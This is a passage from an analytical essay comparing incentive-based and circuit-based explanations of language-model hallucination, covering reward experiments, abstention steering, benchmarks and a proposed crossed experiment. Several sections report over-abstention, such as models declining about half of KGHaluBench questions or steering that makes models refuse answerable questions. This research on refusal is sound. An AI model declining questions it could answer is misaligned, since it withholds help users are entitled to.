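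The claim that most hallucinations are due to incentives is too vague to test unless it specifies a starting model, a change and what stays fixed. Wei and colleagues' reward experiments support a claim that does. When answering from memory, Llama made about two-thirds fewer errors after training with the ternary reward than with the binary one, without any deliberate repair of the model's signals. That figure doesn't show how many errors a repair would have removed.

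### Would rescoring remove errors like the Karpathy one?

In the example, 76 errors remain after the model learns to follow its faulty signal. A stricter scoring rule won't remove them without also removing the right answers, because the signal is active for both. When the signal is active, the model is right on 574 of 650 questions, or 88%, so a one-point penalty for each error still favours answering all 650. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% confidence target, those answers would score 574 − 684, or −110, and the model would do best to answer nothing.

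Claude's error about Karpathy would belong with these 76 if recognizing his name suppressed its abstention, as Lindsey and colleagues propose. In a similar case from their preprint, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama in May 2025 for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and all three invented one. DeepSeek placed the dissertation at Harvard, and Llama placed it at MIT. ChatGPT gave the right university, Carnegie Mellon, but the wrong title and year. It probably had some information about Kalai, in which case a signal that tracked only the familiarity of his name would not have stopped it from answering.

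A defender of the incentive account could reply that real models have more than one signal and a penalty would train them to use better ones. Claude's known-answer features were less active for Karpathy than for Michael Jordan, so a model trained with a penalty might learn to abstain at that intermediate level. Rescoring would then remove some errors of this kind. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since the abstention training that Zhang and colleagues tested was no better at picking out wrong answers than a measure based on the unchanged model's outputs.

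Researchers could test the two accounts directly with two sets of questions that a model can't answer, one about well-known people and one about obscure people. Guesses about well-known people succeed more often, so the researchers would have to match the sets for how often a guess is right. They could then train the model with and without a penalty for errors. If familiarity controls abstention, errors about well-known people should fall more slowly. The incentive account gives no reason to expect a difference when guesses in both sets are equally likely to be right.

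### Would a better signal help a model rewarded for guessing?

In the example, repairing the signal doesn't help a model that always answers, but it does reduce the points a model loses by abstaining. Under binary grading, a model that follows the faulty signal scores 46 points lower per thousand questions than one that always answers, while a model that follows the repaired signal scores 20 points lower. OpenAI has accepted a loss of about that size, since gpt-5-thinking-mini got two fewer SimpleQA questions right per hundred than o4-mini. A better signal might therefore lead to more cautious models even if leaderboards kept their present scoring rules.

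Developers can also make a model more cautious without changing its reward, either by steering it or by using a separate system to block doubtful answers. The quality of the signal that indicates whether an answer is doubtful would then matter even for a model trained to guess.

Itai and colleagues tested steering on Qwen3-4B with 128 pairs of questions for each reason to abstain. Each pair had one question the model should answer and one it shouldn't. Adding an abstention direction in some middle layers also made the model decline more of the questions it should have answered. In the early layers, steering often made the text collapse, for instance into repeated tokens. The researchers highlight the steering strength that changed abstention most with little collapse.

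Directions computed from closely matched pairs had larger effects than directions computed from separately collected sets of questions. Separate sets can differ in topic and wording as well as in whether the model should answer, so a direction computed from them may capture all of these differences.

One way to limit unnecessary abstention is to steer a model only when it already shows some sign that it may answer wrongly. *Dr. No* (2026) applies this idea to models that process both images and text. While the model processes the prompt, the method raises features associated with abstention, suppresses features associated with committing to an answer, or does both. The gated versions do this only if abstention-related features are already active. The gate makes the model less likely to decline everything, but it can't help when those features are inactive, which may well be the case for the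 most confident errors.

A developer could instead make doubtful answers sound less certain. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) identifies a direction in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models that tracks how much uncertainty a response expresses, and steering along it changes the wording. The study separately estimates how much a model's possible answers differ in meaning. Sampling several answers gives this estimate but takes extra computation. A probe that reads the last token of the question avoids sampling, but it only predicts the result.

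It may be harder to change what a model says about its own knowledge than to make it decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it knew particular entities and compared its preference for "Yes" or "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities, and steering with the entity features changed this preference only slightly.

Any of these methods should at least do better than instructing a model to abstain when it lacks the answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares such an instruction with a composite system that adds a second component. On a set of 50 questions, the instruction alone reduced hallucinations to zero in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the composite could not reduce them further. In the older GPT-3.5-turbo, the composite lowered the rate from 6% to 4%, a difference of one question. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also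 abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

The study's other test consists of 100 questions on which abstaining is always right, so a system that declined every question would get a perfect score. *KGHaluBench* (2026) includes questions that models should answer, which makes both the benefits and the drawbacks of abstaining easier to see. Responses from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated in 30.0% of its responses and Gemma in 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often.

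Several other models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined about half of the questions. *KGHaluBench* treats this as over-abstention and recommends that models at least tell users how to find reliable information when they decline. Declining half is excessive only if the model could have answered many of those questions, which the rate alone doesn't show.

### Letter counts, misconceptions and long answers

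Some errors fit neither account well. DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of the Ds in DEEPSEEK is within the scope of Kalai and colleagues' theorem, under the heading of "poor models". For a family of models, let opt be the lowest error rate that any classifier built from one of them can achieve on the Is-It-Valid problem. The classifier can use any probability threshold. Then every model in the family satisfies:

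err ≥ 2·opt − max|V_c|/min|E_c| − δ

If no model in the family can tell right counts from wrong ones, they will all produce wrong counts. This is true but doesn't explain much, since it nearly restates that the models are bad at counting. Kalai and colleagues' comparison with DeepSeek-R1 is more informative. R1, which reasons at length before answering, spelled out the word letter by letter and reached the right number. A better procedure fixed the mistake without requiring the model to abstain.

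The incentive account can still explain why DeepSeek-V3 gave a number even though the prompt asked for one only if the model knew it. The circuit account might explain this too, if a "known answer" feature is active for simple questions about common words. But the experiments on that circuit didn't include counting questions.

Widely repeated misconceptions are harder for both accounts to explain. Kalai and colleagues attribute them to "garbage in, garbage out", meaning that a model copies false statements from its corpus, but don't analyze them formally. Their theorem about rare facts assumes an error-free corpus, so it doesn't cover popular myths, which are false and appear often. A confidence target doesn't help much either, because a model that gives a myth a 90% probability will still state it under a 75% target. On the circuit account, a familiar topic would suppress abstention, but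 here the model has learned something false rather than lacking a fact in the ordinary sense.

Outdated facts are similar. A model trained before an election may name the previous officeholder with high confidence and no internal signal of ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) treats grading that rewards confident fabrication as only one of four sources of hallucination. The others are training data (including outdated and conflicting information), limits on what any model can compute or learn, and a trade-off between creativity and accuracy.

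Kalai and colleagues also mention questions unlike those in the training data, such as "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model that gets this wrong may still have learned how much a pound is.

It isn't obvious how to count errors in long responses. Kalai and colleagues extend their theorem to biographies and other open-ended requests by treating a response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood. If a biography makes 20 independent claims, each with a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all 20 are true is about 67%. With a confidence target of 75%, a model scored this way should decline to write the biography, even though the biography would probably contain at most one false claim. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that measuring degrees of hallucination would be more natural in such cases.

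The circuit account has a different difficulty with long responses. In the cases involving names, Lindsey and colleagues traced the decision to answer or decline from the opening of the response. But a model may be right to start answering and then make a mistake several hundred words later, and a circuit that governs the opening may have little to do with that mistake.

Features other than those for entity recognition might matter more in some cases. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports features associated with particular errors, such as substituting one number or entity for another. If these features contribute to the errors, entity recognition is only one of several internal causes of hallucination, and repairing it would leave the others in place.

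### Does the circuit recur in other models?

Kalai and colleagues' theorem applies to any kind of language model, so it could be correct even if every model hallucinated through a different mechanism. The circuit account could explain hallucination in general only if other models hallucinate through mechanisms similar to Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

Similar signals occur in different models, but their causal roles seem to differ, as Che and Li found when they swapped familiarity values between names in Llama and Gemma. In another test, they made questions about unknown entities look more familiar at an early layer, which reduced abstention, and then restored the original familiarity value at a later layer. This reversed only 26% of the effect in Llama and 9% in Gemma, which suggests that the early change did not work mainly through the later value.

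Most of the influence therefore seems to travel by other routes, although Che and Li note that later parts of a network can compensate for an edit and make the direction look less important than it is. It is also hard to decide whether two models have the same circuit. Che and Li cite research in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starts found different features. A feature missing from one model's list might still be in that model under another description.

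All the circuit experiments described so far used transformers. State-space models would be a useful comparison because they carry information forward in a compressed running state instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. If they learned to abstain through a similar default and suppressing signal, training would seem to favour that arrangement regardless of architecture. If they abstained equally well by other means, the incentive account would be unaffected, but the circuit account would describe only one of several mechanisms that can control whether a model answers.

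### Where each side overstates its case

Kalai and colleagues write that because exams penalise uncertainty, language models are "always in 'test-taking' mode". This can't be literally true, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half the questions on SimpleQA, where a wrong guess would have scored no worse than declining. They also claim that hallucinations persist because most major benchmarks reward guessing, although their survey didn't measure any effect on models.

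The incentive-based argument for rescoring compares a hypothetical Model A, which signals uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates, with a similar Model B that always guesses when unsure. Model B scores higher under binary grading. The argument is sound, but it gives Model A a perfect signal of when it doesn't know the answer, which real models lack. In the numerical example, abstaining whenever the signal indicates ignorance would reduce errors from 380 to zero if the signal were perfect. With the faulty signal, abstaining reduces errors only to 76 and also loses correct answers to 30 questions that the model knows.

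The most common overstatement in circuit-based accounts is to treat a feature as the cause of hallucination because it accompanies hallucination or because steering with it has a large effect. *HalluSAE* concludes that its features support the view that "specific neural mechanisms" drive hallucinations. But the researchers chose features whose strongest activity occurred only in hallucinated samples, so an association with hallucination is expected. The features' consistent link with particular types of error is more interesting, but it is still a correlation, and *HalluSAE* presents causal interventions as a promising next step.

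Large steering effects can lead to the same mistake, as Che and Li's tests of the entity features showed. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful and describe their circuit as only part of the mechanism.

Mohsin and colleagues overstate a different claim, that models free of hallucination are "mathematically impossible". Their proof numbers all possible models and all possible inputs, then defines the correct output for each input so that it differs from the output of the model with the same number. Every model is then wrong at least once. However, "I don't know" would also count as wrong, so the proof doesn't show that a model must ever state a falsehood. Their result about undecidable problems has the same limitation, because it covers only models that output yes or no.

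### An experiment that crosses reward with repair

The most direct way to compare the accounts would be to change both the reward and the familiarity signal in one experiment. Researchers would first ask a model each question many times to find out which ones it can answer. They would then train four copies of the model, two with a binary reward and two with a reward that ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. In one copy from each pair, they would correct the familiarity signal during both training and testing, for example by setting it to its typical value for answerable questions when the original model could answer, and to its typical value for unanswerable questions when it could not.

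| | Binary reward | Reward that favours abstaining over error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal unchanged | Few abstentions and many errors | Fewer errors, with many of the rest about familiar names |
| Signal repaired | The accounts may disagree | Fewest errors, if the signal guides abstention |

The two accounts can still disagree about the model with a repaired signal and a binary reward. If training makes it answer everything, as in the numerical example, the repair will have no effect. If it makes fewer errors than the copy with the faulty signal and the same reward, the signal must limit guessing even when the reward discourages abstention. That would be strong evidence against the view that a better signal is useless until the scoring changes. If the repair has no effect even when the reward favours abstaining, the familiarity signal probably isn't what limits the model's ability to abstain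 at the right times.

Repairing the signal would be the difficult part. Che and Li's results suggest keeping it within its natural range, because larger changes can trigger behaviour that the signal doesn't normally control. But changing it in only one place may not be enough. Refusals fell by 6 percentage points when they replaced the value of a direction for refusing instructions at one token in one layer, and by 45 points when they removed the direction at every layer and token. A repair might therefore fail because researchers edited too little of the network, so they should first check that the edit affects abstention in the original model.

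The repair would also use information that no ordinary assistant would have about which questions the model can answer. That is acceptable in a test of causes, but the result wouldn't show that developers could build a signal that provides this information. A useful control would state the same information in the prompt. If that reduced errors as much as the internal edit did, the benefit would come from the information and not from anything special about the circuit.

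The researchers would also need to report how many questions each model answers, not just its hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The first hallucinates on only 0.05% of all questions but answers only about 5% correctly, while the second hallucinates on 8% and answers 72% correctly. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the share of questions answered (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (risk), and comparing models at the same coverage.

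It would be best to do this separately for obscure people, for famous people about whom the model lacks a particular fact, and for false facts the model has learned. A model could abstain more on all three and still improve mainly on the obscure people. Letter-counting questions would be a good further check, because repairing the signal for familiar names should not affect them. If errors on those questions also fell, the edit would probably be making the model more cautious in general.
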